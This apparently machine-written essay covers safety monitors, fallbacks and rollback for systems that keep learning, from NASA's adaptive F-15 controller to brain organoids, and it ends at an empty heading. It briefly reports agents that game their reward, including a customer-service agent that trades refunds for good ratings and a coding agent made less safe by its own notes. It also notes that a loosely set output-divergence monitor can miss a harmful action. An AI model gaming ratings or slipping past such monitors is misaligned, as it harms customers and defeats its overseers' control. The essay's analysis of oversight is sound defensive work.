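In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight on a modified F-15. The aim was to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The networks watched the difference between how the aircraft should have responded and how it did respond, and added corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the learning rule, which in slightly simplified form is:

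dW/dt = −G (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)

W stands for the weights, B for the network's inputs and Z for a signal based on the error. G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero, so they can't grow indefinitely.

The networks ran on one experimental computer with no backup. The conventional controller and the main safety monitor ran on the aircraft's own quadruply redundant flight computers, so a fault in the experimental computer wouldn't disable them.

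The worst case the engineers considered was a "hardover", in which the network suddenly drives a control surface as far as it will go and holds it there. Their first monitor switched the network off if the aircraft went outside set limits on speed, altitude, angle, rotation or acceleration. When they inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a hardover in roll, the aircraft never crossed a limit, so the monitor didn't switch the network off.

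They therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It allowed commands to change at full speed within a moving window. The window drifted slowly towards the current command, so the network could still make a large correction if it did so gradually. If a command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window. The limiter then slowed the command, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. With this limiter, the same hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

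To check the limiter, Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, or 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They didn't fly conditions in which the simulated load exceeded 80% of the aircraft's design limit, unless further analysis showed that the simulation's artificial stick movements had caused the excess. Simulating failures throughout an operation is also a good way to test fallbacks in other fields, because a handover that works in level flight may fail halfway through a turn.

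Engineers on the ground could also watch the weights in real time. In the first version, the networks had only 23 inputs in total, with about one weight for each, so a person could follow the weights on a chart, which would be impossible with a million synapses.

#### What the flights showed

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) reports on the first flights, in 2006. To imitate damage, the engineers made the aircraft less stable or froze one of its two main tail surfaces. Two pilots rated how well it handled, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The networks generally helped when the aircraft was less stable. The table gives the ratings for precise formation flying with a frozen surface.

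| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5 on one flight, 3 on another | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| 2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| 4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 sideways |

Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the average rating for the normal position worsened from 4 to 5 with the networks on, but they note that firm conclusions would need more data. That average appears to rest on just five ratings, and pilot A's two ratings without the networks differ by more than the average changed. There is stronger evidence of a related problem, which is that the aircraft was more prone to certain oscillations with the networks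 on. In these oscillations, the pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the motion worse.

Burken and colleagues traced these oscillations to the design of the learning. In both the pitch and roll networks, one input was closely related to the error signal, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. Delays of about a twentieth of a second kept the error from disappearing. As the weight grew, the controller reacted more strongly, which caused oscillation and more error, so the weight grew faster.

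The limits on learning didn't prevent this. The engineers had a mathematical proof that the weights and errors would stay within bounds, but an aircraft can stay within bounds and still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly. They had also set "dead zones", which stopped a network from learning when errors were below 120% of a healthy aircraft's normal error signals. After a simulated failure, some inputs kept learning while others on the same axis didn't. In one flight, an important part of the roll network did most of its learning in the first two seconds and almost none later, when the pilot was struggling with oscillations. A dead zone that suits the system as tested can be wrong for the conditions the learning is meant to handle.

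The redesigned version dropped the troublesome input, learned more slowly, used one dead zone per axis and let weights decay. Burken and colleagues report that, with a frozen surface, it performed significantly better than the old version or no learning.

Bomben and colleagues found that the safety monitor, a floating limiter, worked without interfering with normal flying, though it switched the networks off a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. But they also had to do a great deal of tuning, which they say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". They had wanted an onboard model of the stresses on the airframe as a further monitor, but it needed too much memory and wasn't accurate enough. They limited the test manoeuvres instead, but a pilot in a damaged aircraft can't limit manoeuvres in this way.

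#### What aviation authorities allow

These were research flights, and civil authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, but not learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats the safety of "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, as a separate problem from that of "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and favours an incremental approach.

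Adaptation is easier to accept when it is bounded. NASA describes an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket that borrows ideas from the X-15. It adjusts the gain of a conventional controller within fixed limits, so engineers can analyse the highest and lowest settings before launch. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, covers the use of a monitor and a backup to contain a complex function that engineers can't fully verify. Its methods could apply to a system that learns, but meeting the standard wouldn't by itself get such a system approved.

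### Where the aviation method stops

The F-15's monitor worked because engineers could describe danger with a few numbers, such as acceleration, that sensors measure many times a second, and because they had a conventional controller that could fly the aircraft. Some devices with adaptive hardware meet both conditions. A robot arm controlled by a neuromorphic chip can have limits on speed, force and position, and a simple circuit can stop it. The same limits would work if a neural culture controlled the arm, because the monitor doesn't need any data about the culture's synapses.

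Other uses meet the conditions only in part. A bank could switch from a fraud detector to a set of fixed rules if the share of payments it refused left the range seen in testing. But the detector could keep refusing 1% of payments while refusing fewer fraudsters and more honest customers. The bank would notice only when it found out which refusals were mistakes, perhaps weeks later. A fallback that depends on such late information can only limit further harm.

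General-purpose systems are the hardest case. No short list of measurements separates a safe email from a harmful one, because the difference may depend on who receives it. Stopping the system isn't always safe either, since an assistant that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system could leave both copies unusable.

Such a system could fall back on the frozen version that evaluators tested. A monitor could compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next word, and switch to the frozen version when the difference gets too large. This method needs no definition of harm, but it also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. A tight limit would therefore block much of what the system had usefully learned. Loosening the limit would let through a harmful action that takes only a few unusual words. The frozen version is also too complex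 for anyone to verify the way engineers verify a backup flight controller. For hardware that nobody can copy or freeze, such as a neural culture, this fallback is available only if an ordinary computer can do the same job.

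## Returning to an earlier state

A backup controller limits the harm for the moment, but the operator still has a system that has learned something it shouldn't have. The usual remedy is a rollback, and people use that word for three different operations:

- Restoring the exact state puts every weight, and everything else that holds learned state, back to its earlier value.
- Restoring the earlier behaviour gets the system to respond as it used to, whatever has happened inside it.
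- Replacing the unit takes the device out of service and puts another in its place.

Old test results become valid again without further work only if the system is restored exactly. Likewise, a replacement is a new system unless it is an exact copy. If an operator restores only the original system's behaviour, it may give its old answers on every input tested but different answers on others. It may also respond differently to the next update, as Bakman and colleagues' fragile networks did.

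| Substrate | Restore the exact state? | Restore the earlier behaviour? | Replace the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital systems, including Loihi 2 | Yes, if somebody saved everything that holds learned state | Yes, by restoring the state | Yes, with an exact copy |
| Phase-change and other analogue memory | Only approximately | Usually, after recalibration | Usually, after recalibrating the new chip |
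| Self-organised nanowire network | No | Perhaps, by retraining | Yes, but the new network needs its own training |
| Living neurons | No | Sometimes, by retraining | Yes, but the new culture needs its own training |

### What a digital checkpoint leaves out

Loading a checkpoint restores every weight in a digital system exactly, but saving the rest of the system's state is harder. Hajizada and colleagues' object recogniser keeps its stored patterns on the Loihi 2 chip and their labels on a host computer. Suppose neuron 41 held the pattern for a mug on Monday. On Tuesday the operator cleared the chip and taught it again in a different order, so neuron 41 now holds the pattern for a stapler. If the operator restored Monday's weights but kept Tuesday's label table, the system would label mugs as staplers.

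Saving a record of the changes to the weights, instead of the weights themselves, is risky because reversing the changes may not restore the original values. For example, if a weight is at 120 and can't go above 127, a learning rule that tries to add 19 will only raise it to 127. Subtracting 19 later gives 108 instead of 120. A complete log of inputs works better on this system, because an operator can use it to rerun the learning exactly, up to any moment.

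Agents that keep notes or write their own tools need the same care. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less safe because of its notes, so reloading its weights would not have helped. The notes, tools, instructions and weights should all be restored from the same moment, since an older model may misread notes that a newer one wrote.

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the system has already done. Loading an earlier version of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would stop it from trading refunds for good ratings, but it would not recover the money already refunded. Customers would also still reward refunds with good ratings, so the restored agent could easily learn the same behavior again. The operator has to remove the cause, perhaps by hiding the ratings from the agent, and repair the damage separately.

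The checkpoint also has to date from before the trouble began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If a monitor typically needs ten days to detect a slow change, a week of daily checkpoints isn't enough. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so 90 daily checkpoints fit on an ordinary hard drive. But if a company runs a separately trained copy of that model for each of a million users, saving every copy just once takes 16 petabytes.

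### Removing one lesson and keeping the rest

In *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, Konduru (2026) argues that nobody can reliably undo behaviour learned in shared weights, because each weight serves many behaviours and new learning gets mixed up with old. Konduru's alternative, reversible behavioural learning, freezes the original weights and puts new learning into a separate module, such as an adapter, so that detaching the module leaves the original model exactly as it was.

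Konduru measures success with a recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of output probabilities is from another. If learning moves a model 2.0 away from the original and a rollback leaves it 0.5 away, RF is 0.75.

In Konduru's tests on small Qwen2.5 models, detachable modules had an RF score of 1 and changes to shared weights had a score of 0. Both scores follow from the set-up. The detachable modules left the original weights unchanged, so there was nothing to restore. In the shared-weight tests, Konduru altered the original weights and kept no copy, so the distance after the "reset" equals the distance before it, and RF has to be 0. The lemma behind the argument also covers only cases where nobody kept an exact snapshot.

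The argument therefore fails if someone kept a full checkpoint. Loading it restores the original weights, so D falls to zero and RF is 1. Konduru uses the same reasoning to prove that detachable modules are reversible.

The numbers may also be unreliable. A separate table gives recoveries of 30% and 40% for the two model sizes that score 0 elsewhere. Another lists a divergence of 9.63, although Konduru says the measure can't exceed about 0.69.

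The argument still holds in a narrower form, because restoring a checkpoint removes everything the system learned after it, good or bad. Suppose a model learns a customer's filing system in January, a harmful shortcut in February and a new tax rule in March. Going back to the end of January removes both the shortcut and the tax rule. If each lesson had its own adapter, the operator could detach February's and keep March's. But Konduru didn't test several modules at once, and an adapter trained in March with February's attached might not work properly without it.

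Adapters also solve most of the storage problem. A common type represents the changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights with two thin tables. At a typical setting, these hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1% of the size.

Konduru's warning applies best to neural cultures, which the paper doesn't discuss. Many behaviours in a culture share the same synapses and nobody can take a snapshot of it, so it nearly meets the conditions of the lemma. The remaining option is to train the unwanted behaviour away, but even in one of Shao and colleagues' self-trained language models, that barely worked.

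### Writing analogue weights back

An operator can save the intended weights of a phase-change chip in a file, but can't write them back precisely. IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit, a free simulator, has a noise model based on measurements of real phase-change cells. For cells with a maximum conductance of 25 microsiemens, the model gives a typical writing error of about 1 microsiemens, or 4% of the maximum, across the upper half of the range.

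A network can tolerate errors of this size if engineers prepare it for them. Joshi and colleagues trained an image classifier with noise, and it was still about 94% accurate just after they wrote its weights into cells. But the restored chip needs its own safety test, because its average accuracy can be similar to that of the earlier state even if it answers individual inputs differently.

The error after a restoration depends on where the saved values came from. If the file holds the intended weights, each restoration starts from those weights and the error stays around 4%. If the operator instead reads the chip, saves the readings and later writes them back, each cycle adds new error to the old. Independent errors of 4% per cycle build up to about 20% after 25 cycles, because the total grows with the square root of the number of cycles. With a chip that learns in place, the operator has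 to save readings, because no file of the learned weights exists until someone reads the chip.

Rewriting the weights also restarts the drift. Suppose a chip's conductances have halved over 12 days and its operator has doubled the outputs to compensate. If the operator rewrites the weights at full strength and also restores the saved correction, every output will be twice what it should be. It is safer to rewrite the weights, let the fast early drift pass, measure a new correction and then test the chip.

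### The circuit that depended on its chip

Even a perfect copy of a configuration can fail on different hardware. The best-known example comes from a 1996 paper by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections can be set by loading a file, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone.

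A program evolved the circuit without a human designer. It generated random configurations for a block of 10 by 10 cells, tried each one on the real chip, and bred new configurations from the best. After several thousand generations, it had a configuration that did the job almost perfectly, without the clock signal that a conventional design would use to time the tones.

Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They were probably acting through side effects that digital designers work to suppress, such as electromagnetic coupling or small disturbances in the power supply. The evolutionary process did not select against these effects, because Thompson scored each circuit only on its output.

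Thompson then loaded the same configuration into a different block of the same chip, where it performed about 7% worse. The file was correct, but it recorded only the switch settings, not the physical properties of the silicon that the circuit had come to depend on. A second chip with the same part number would differ from the first at least as much as one corner of a chip differs from another.

Fischer and colleagues describe a related problem, the "reality gap", in networks trained in simulation and then transferred to a physical device. Noise and manufacturing tolerances that the simulation leaves out can make the transfer fail. Thompson's circuit learned on real hardware instead, but in both cases the learned values suited one set of physical conditions and had to work in another. This makes mortal computation hard to back up. A checkpoint from such a device is fully reliable only on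 the device that produced it, and perhaps only near the same temperature.

Reusing a learned configuration can still save a lot of work. In the new position, about 100 more generations restored perfect performance, compared with the thousands that the original search took. An operator who moves a learned configuration to a new chip should expect to do some further training and a full test.

Self-organised nanowire networks are even harder to return to an earlier state, because no one can set their junctions individually. An operator can switch off the power and let much of the stored state decay, but this erases both wanted and unwanted recent learning and does not restore any particular earlier state.

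### An organoid that learned and forgot

No method can read all the synapses in living tissue or set them to chosen strengths, so any rollback has to aim at restoring earlier behaviour. In a recent experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, the equipment could record from up to 1,024 channels and stimulate through at most 32 electrodes, all on the side of the organoid that touched the chip, whereas the university says such organoids can contain several million neurons.

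In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues had mouse organoids balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Software signalled the pole's angle by stimulating two neurons at varying rates, and pushed the cart left or right according to the firing of two others. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The task ran in 15-minute cycles, usually with 45 minutes' rest between them.

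The organoid received no feedback while it was balancing. After each attempt, the software compared the average balancing time over the last five attempts with the average over the last 20. It delivered about 300 milliseconds of pulses to a separate group of neurons only if the recent average was lower. In the "adaptive" version of this training, a reinforcement learning program chose which pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had previously led to better balancing.

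A cycle counted as proficient if its 90th-percentile balancing time passed 20.5 seconds, a threshold that the best random controller rarely reached in simulation.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 131 | 2.3% |
| Pulses to five randomly chosen neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive pairs, alternating with the other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive pairs in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

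UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports the result as a rise from 4.5% to 46%. This compares a random condition that alternated with others to adaptive training that ran without interruption. The fairer comparison is within the alternating experiments, where the figures were 4.4% for random and 22.8% for adaptive training. The random pulses also went to five neurons and the adaptive ones to two, so the choice of neurons may not explain the whole difference. The cycles came from only 16 organoids, so they amount to fewer independent tests than the table suggests, but a fivefold difference is still hard to dismiss.

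The skill didn't last. After the 45-minute rest, performance was back at its baseline, according to UC Santa Cruz.

### Whether forgetting counts as rollback

This sounds convenient for an overseer, because if a culture learns an unwanted behavior, the operator could stop the task, wait an hour and start again.

An organoid whose performance returns to baseline after a few hours is probably not in the same state as before. Robbins and colleagues found that performance rose and fell in patterns lasting several hours, which they took as a sign that network states persisted rather than starting fresh in each cycle. The networks' activity also kept changing over hours in no clear direction.

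The organoid may also retain hidden traces of the skill. People who seem to have forgotten something often relearn it faster than they learned it the first time, an effect psychologists call savings. An operator could look for this by training the organoid again after its rest and comparing the two learning curves. Faster relearning would mean that some trace had survived that the baseline score didn't show.

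Konduru's recoverability factor could measure how much behaviour returns after a rollback, provided it allows for noise. If two readings of an unchanged culture typically differ by 0.3, and training moves the culture by 2.0, even a perfect rollback would score only 0.85. The operator has to measure this maximum score first, or a successful rollback will look like a partial failure.

The operator can't choose where forgetting leads, either. It moves the culture back towards its untrained behaviour, never to an earlier well-trained state, and removes useful skills along with harmful ones. Operators are also likely to lose this kind of rollback as the systems become more capable. David Haussler, one of the leaders of the Santa Cruz work, expects that lasting improvement will require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. If such organoids work, they will no longer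 forget their training in this way.

Forgetting can therefore count as restoring earlier behaviour, as long as somebody tests for it afterwards. It should never count as restoring the state.

### Freezing living tissue

Stopping all molecular movement would at least stop a culture from changing. Ordinary freezing is unsuitable because it causes an obvious loss of synaptic connections. Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the water in the tissue with protective chemicals, then cooling the tissue so fast that it sets as a glass.

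German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, did this with slices of adult mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick. The slices included the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers cooled them to −196°C, stored them for up to a week and rewarmed them within seconds.

Afterwards, the neurons fired and the synapses carried signals. Strong stimulation also produced long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength that most neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory. At one well-studied type of synapse, potentiation was 138% in vitrified slices and 158% in fresh ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

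After freezing, one class of neuron also needed more current to fire, short-term changes at its synapses were weaker, and the slices used about a quarter less oxygen. A readout fitted before the freezing might misinterpret such tissue even if every synapse were intact. When the researchers tried whole brains, only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue. The slices also deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours under any conditions, so the researchers could not follow them for long.

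German and colleagues induced the potentiation after rewarming. This is good evidence that the tissue could still store something new, but not that anything stored earlier was still there. They argue that vitrification probably doesn't harmfully distort synaptic strengths, because the balance between excitation and inhibition was unchanged. But that balance is an average over many synapses, so it could stay the same while individual synapses grew or shrank, and what a network has learned depends on the individual synapses.

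In 2015, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that nematode worms kept a learned response to a smell after vitrification, which is some evidence that learned behaviour can survive the process. These worms were intact animals with only 302 neurons, so the result may not carry over to a culture on electrodes.

An equivalent test for cultures would be fairly simple to design. Experimenters would train cultures, vitrify and rewarm them, and test them before any retraining. They would need two comparison groups, one that received the protective chemicals without the cooling and one that had never learned the task. Pole-balancing would be a poor choice of task, because cultures lose the skill within an hour even without vitrification.

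Even if vitrification succeeded, it would work more like a pause than a checkpoint. An operator can save a model to a file while it keeps running, but nobody can duplicate a culture, so freezing it takes it out of use. A pause could still be valuable, for example to keep a culture from changing between its safety test and its delivery to a customer, if the tissue behaved the same after rewarming as it did in the test.

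### Keeping cultures in reserve

Living hardware needs routine replacement because its cells die. Cortical Labs says the CL1's life-support system can keep cells alive for up to six months. In the 2024 paper *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, Fred Jordan and colleagues at FinalSpark reported lifetimes of more than 100 days for the organoids on their platform. Both figures come from the companies, and a culture may stop being useful well before it dies. If each culture lasts six months, a rack of 20 CL1 units needs 40 new cultures a year, or about one every nine days.

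The Debrief's *Scientists Grew Human Brain Organoids for Years* reports that a team kept organoids alive for almost six years. The organoids continued to mature during that time, apparently on a schedule like that of a real brain. If an operator keeps a reserve culture alive for a year after testing it, the culture will therefore no longer be in the state that passed the test.

Frozen reserves avoid this, as long as the laboratory freezes them young. In *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues (2026) vitrified human organoids 20 days after they began to develop, rewarmed them the next day and grew them alongside untreated ones. Between weeks 18 and 21, the two groups had similar numbers of active electrodes and similar firing rates. Another batch survived more than a year in storage but ended up smaller than normal, with more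 dying cells and more dividing ones. The researchers had frozen that batch later, at day 35, so the long storage may not explain these differences.

*Reliability of high-quantity human brain organoids* reports a similar recovery after three months in liquid nitrogen. Those organoids were frozen at 18 days old, when they consisted mostly of progenitor cells, which had not yet turned into neurons. Freezing at this age preserves cells that can later form a network but have not yet been trained.

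Starting again from frozen organoids also means a long wait. If a device needs organoids as mature as those Stokes and colleagues recorded from at week 18, the laboratory has to thaw them about 15 weeks ahead. That is slightly longer than 100 days, so an operator whose organoids last 100 days would need to start growing each successor before its predecessor went into service. The Santa Cruz team put its mouse organoids on chips at day 25, so the delay depends heavily on the species and the task.

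One spare per device is unlikely to be enough, because cultures vary widely. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, only 44% of identically prepared cultures were of the best-performing type. At that rate, an operator needs six spares to be at least 95% sure that one or more is of that type.

### Retraining from a log

A new or misbehaving culture needs training, and the operator might try to provide it using a complete record of what the culture's predecessor received. The operator could replay the recorded pulses, or rerun the original training program and let it respond to the current culture.

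Replaying the pulses is unlikely to reproduce an earlier state. The Santa Cruz software chose its pairs of neurons for one organoid, and the same electrodes would reach different cells in another. Even within one organoid, Robbins and colleagues found that the same pair of pulses could improve or worsen balancing, depending on the network's state at the time. Replaying the pulses also can't reproduce the synapses' spontaneous changes.

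Rerunning the training program is more promising than trying to restore the earlier state. Trained organoids with very different connections controlled the pole with similar patterns of activity, which suggests that a training rule can restore a behaviour without restoring the state behind it. The public data release for *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins 2025) includes the training software and the recordings, so other laboratories can try this on their own tissue. They would have to test the result as a new system, because tissue that controls a pole in a similar way may not respond similarly to other inputs.

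A log can also help the operator find out what went wrong. If the bad behaviour began after a particular batch of inputs, the operator can leave that batch out when training the next culture. On a digital chip, the operator could also rerun the whole history with and without the suspect batch and compare the results.

Hybrid systems complicate both retraining and replacement. Barros and colleagues describe a "codependent" system, in which an AI program and a living culture adapt to each other so closely that neither can do the task without the other's changing state. Reloading last month's program would pair it with a culture that has changed since then, while replacing the culture leaves a program adapted to the old one. The quickest fix is to keep the trained program and let the new culture adapt to it, but if the program had learned the fault, the new system will have it too. It is safer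 to return the program to its untrained version and train both halves again.

### Retiring a culture

When a culture has behaved dangerously and nobody knows why, the operator should usually retire it. Only retirement is certain to remove what the tissue has learned, since no other copy exists. It also loses little compared with the effort of an investigation, because the culture would have died within months anyway.

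Operators can also retire cultures on a schedule, before anything goes wrong. A culture that serves for 30 days has less time to drift than one that serves for 100, but operators then need about 12 replacements a year instead of four. If evaluators have followed cultures made by the same procedure for only 30 days, their results don't support using one after day 30.

Apart from any question about the tissue's welfare, destroying a culture destroys the evidence of what happened inside it. Before disposal, the operator should therefore run the standard probes again and keep the recordings, the log and the matching software. Vitrifying the culture may also help, even if no memory can be revived from it. German and colleagues note that vitrified tissue suits detailed structural analysis, so investigators could examine the connections of a failed culture, though they could no longer observe its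 activity.

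## Interpreting internal activity that keeps changing

A monitor that tracks particular neurons will be useful next month only if those neurons still fire under the same conditions. Neuroscientists have spent years studying how often this holds in living brains, where it affects people with brain implants every day.

### Stable behaviour, changing neurons

In representational drift, the set of neurons that respond to a familiar place, smell or task gradually changes while the animal's behaviour stays the same. For *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. A mouse saw white or black walls at the start, ran down a corridor that looked the same on every trial, and had to turn left or right depending on the colour it had seen. For about a month, the researchers imaged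 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to turn what an animal sees into what it does.

The mice performed well throughout, even on the first few trials of each day, so they weren't relearning the task every morning. But the neurons involved kept changing. On a typical day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about whether the trial was white or black. Of the neurons the researchers could follow for at least 15 days, only about 2% carried this information every time.

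The region was not a bystander. When the researchers silenced it in other mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance.

Driscoll and colleagues also built decoders, programs that work out from neural activity which kind of trial a mouse is on. A decoder fitted on one day still did better than chance more than a week later, but it became less accurate with time. For most of the trial, the least steady neurons carried more information than the steadiest ones, even for a decoder several days old. Someone who used only the steadiest neurons to interpret the activity would therefore get an explanation that lasted longer but left out much of what the region was doing.

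Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found an even larger change in the brain area that processes smell. They cemented fine probes into the brains of six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days, presenting the same odours every eight days. A classifier fitted to the first day's activity just after a sniff identified 74% of the odours on that day and 33% on day 32, when chance was 25%. Fitting the classifier to several earlier days combined didn't help.

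About the same share of neurons responded to each odour as before, and a classifier fitted on the day of testing worked nearly as well at the end as at the start. The information about odours was therefore still present, but in different neurons.

In a further experiment, mice learned to flee from an odour that came with a foot shock. They kept fleeing from it even as their neural responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to harmless odours. Frequent exposure to an odour slowed the drift, but the odour's importance to the animal didn't. Schoonover and colleagues measured drift as the angle between patterns of activity on different days, where 90° means that the patterns have nothing in common. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar ones. When the daily exposure stopped, the rate rose to about 1°.

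If cultures of living tissue behave like this part of the brain, testing them every day with a fixed set of probes could stabilise their responses to those probes while everything else drifts. An operator could check for this by keeping some probes in reserve and using them only rarely.

Neural responses drift much less in some parts of the brain. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over six months in the olfactory bulb, which passes information about smells to the region that Schoonover and colleagues studied. An explanation of neural activity may therefore stay accurate much longer at one stage of processing than at the next.

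### What causes the drift

One possible cause of drift is the spontaneous change in synapses that biologists see in cultures. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* points out that if random synaptic change were the only cause, drift should have no particular direction, whereas drift caused by experience should reflect what the animal experienced. Schoonover and colleagues favour a version of the explanation based on experience, in which the smell region learns continually and new learning overwrites old. But experience doesn't always make responses more stable, and some studies of the hippocampus have found that it makes them less stable.

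Internal activity may change even when the network's connections don't. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* describes a model in which the connections stay the same but neurons become more or less excitable, so they join and leave the active group.

The animal's behaviour may also change in ways that nobody measured. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) found that running and arousal affect activity across much of the brain, and can produce apparent drift even in regions that don't respond reliably to the images an animal is seeing. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tested a similar idea in people. They tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more a person's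 gaze differed on the same photograph. The researchers then dimmed the parts that each person had looked at the least and fed the photographs to an artificial vision network. The network's activity drifted in every layer, although its weights were fixed.

An overseer could easily make the same mistake with an AI system by comparing its activity while handling customers' requests in January and in June. The requests will have changed, so the activity will differ even if the system is the same. Using the same test inputs both times avoids this problem.

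Changing behaviour is unlikely to explain all drift, though. Peters, Hope and colleagues (*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, 2026) used a robotic headstage to record how mice moved and pushed as they walked through a maze. When the researchers accounted for these measurements, drift became slightly slower but didn't stop. The measurements didn't include where the mice were looking.

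In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells that feed into part of the hippocampus while mice explored familiar virtual environments, and drift there fell markedly. They also found that drift happened mostly around the transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily. If the same is true of other living systems, the number of sessions since the last check could matter more than the number of hours.

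These causes can operate together, and they call for different responses. An operator can log experience and standardise inputs, and might one day be able to reduce drift that a circuit controls. If the cause is random synaptic change, the operator can only keep checking.

### What can stay the same

Individual neurons may change their roles while the relationships between patterns of activity persist. Peters and colleagues imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. For each of 36 positions in a maze, they recorded the pattern of activity across all the neurons they could track. The average correlation between the patterns for the same position in two different sessions was only 0.33. But positions with similar patterns in one session nearly always had similar patterns in another. The correlation between the two sessions' sets of similarities was 0.96.

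This suggests that the whole set of patterns had rotated but kept its shape. When Peters and colleagues applied the best rotation from one session to another, the correlation between matching patterns rose from 0.33 to 0.98. Some of that rise is automatic, because a rotation across so many neurons can make almost any two sets of 36 patterns look more alike. With the positions scrambled, the correlation still reached 0.50, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.98 is better evidence that the shape survived than the full rise from 0.33.

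Schoonover and colleagues looked for a preserved shape in the smell region and didn't find one. The relationships between odours drifted along with the neurons' responses. One plausible reason is that the researchers deliberately chose odours that were unlike one another, whereas neighbouring places in a maze have a natural order that gives the brain a shape to preserve. If so, interpreters can expect more stability for quantities like position or speed than for unrelated categories.

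Some structure can also persist through large changes in physical connections. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that hibernating mice lost and regrew half of the connections in their memory centres while key hubs survived. A map of such hubs might stay accurate longer than a map of every synapse, but a culture in a dish may not have equivalent hubs.

### How brain implants keep working

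A brain implant for movement or speech uses electrodes to record the activity of neurons, which a decoder turns into cursor movements, words or commands. The decoder can fail if the neurons change what they respond to, or if the electrodes shift slightly and pick up different neurons.

The traditional solution is to recalibrate. The user stops what they are doing and tries to move a cursor to targets, or say sentences, shown on a screen. Engineers then refit the decoder to the new recordings. This works, but it can be tiring for someone who is severely paralysed.

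Newer methods use the fact that neurons in a region tend to rise and fall together. The activity on 100 electrodes may mostly reflect about ten underlying signals:

x = L z + noise

Here x is the recorded activity, z is the list of underlying signals, and L sets how strongly each signal appears on each electrode. Engineers fit the decoder to z instead of x. If some electrodes later pick up different neurons, L changes to L′, but z may still mean the same thing.

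Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Stabilization of a brain–computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces of neural activity*. Their software fits a new L′ to recent activity. The new signals may be in a different orientation from the old ones, so it finds the electrodes that have changed least and looks for the rotation Q that makes this difference as small as possible:

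|L − L′Q|²

The sum covers only those steady electrodes. The software then rotates the new signals to match the old ones and passes them to the original decoder.

Suppose one signal stands for movement to the right and another for movement upwards, and the axes have turned by 60°. A user who tries to move the cursor one unit to the right will see it move half a unit right and 0.87 units up. Turning the axes back by 60° corrects this without refitting the decoder.

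In tests on monkeys, the method restored good control after the researchers deliberately disrupted the recordings, and it didn't require information about what the monkeys were trying to do. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) had similar success over a longer period, recording from monkeys that made the same reaching movements for up to two years. Fixed decoders that used the recorded neurons directly got much worse, while decoders that used aligned underlying signals stayed reliable.

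#### Results in people

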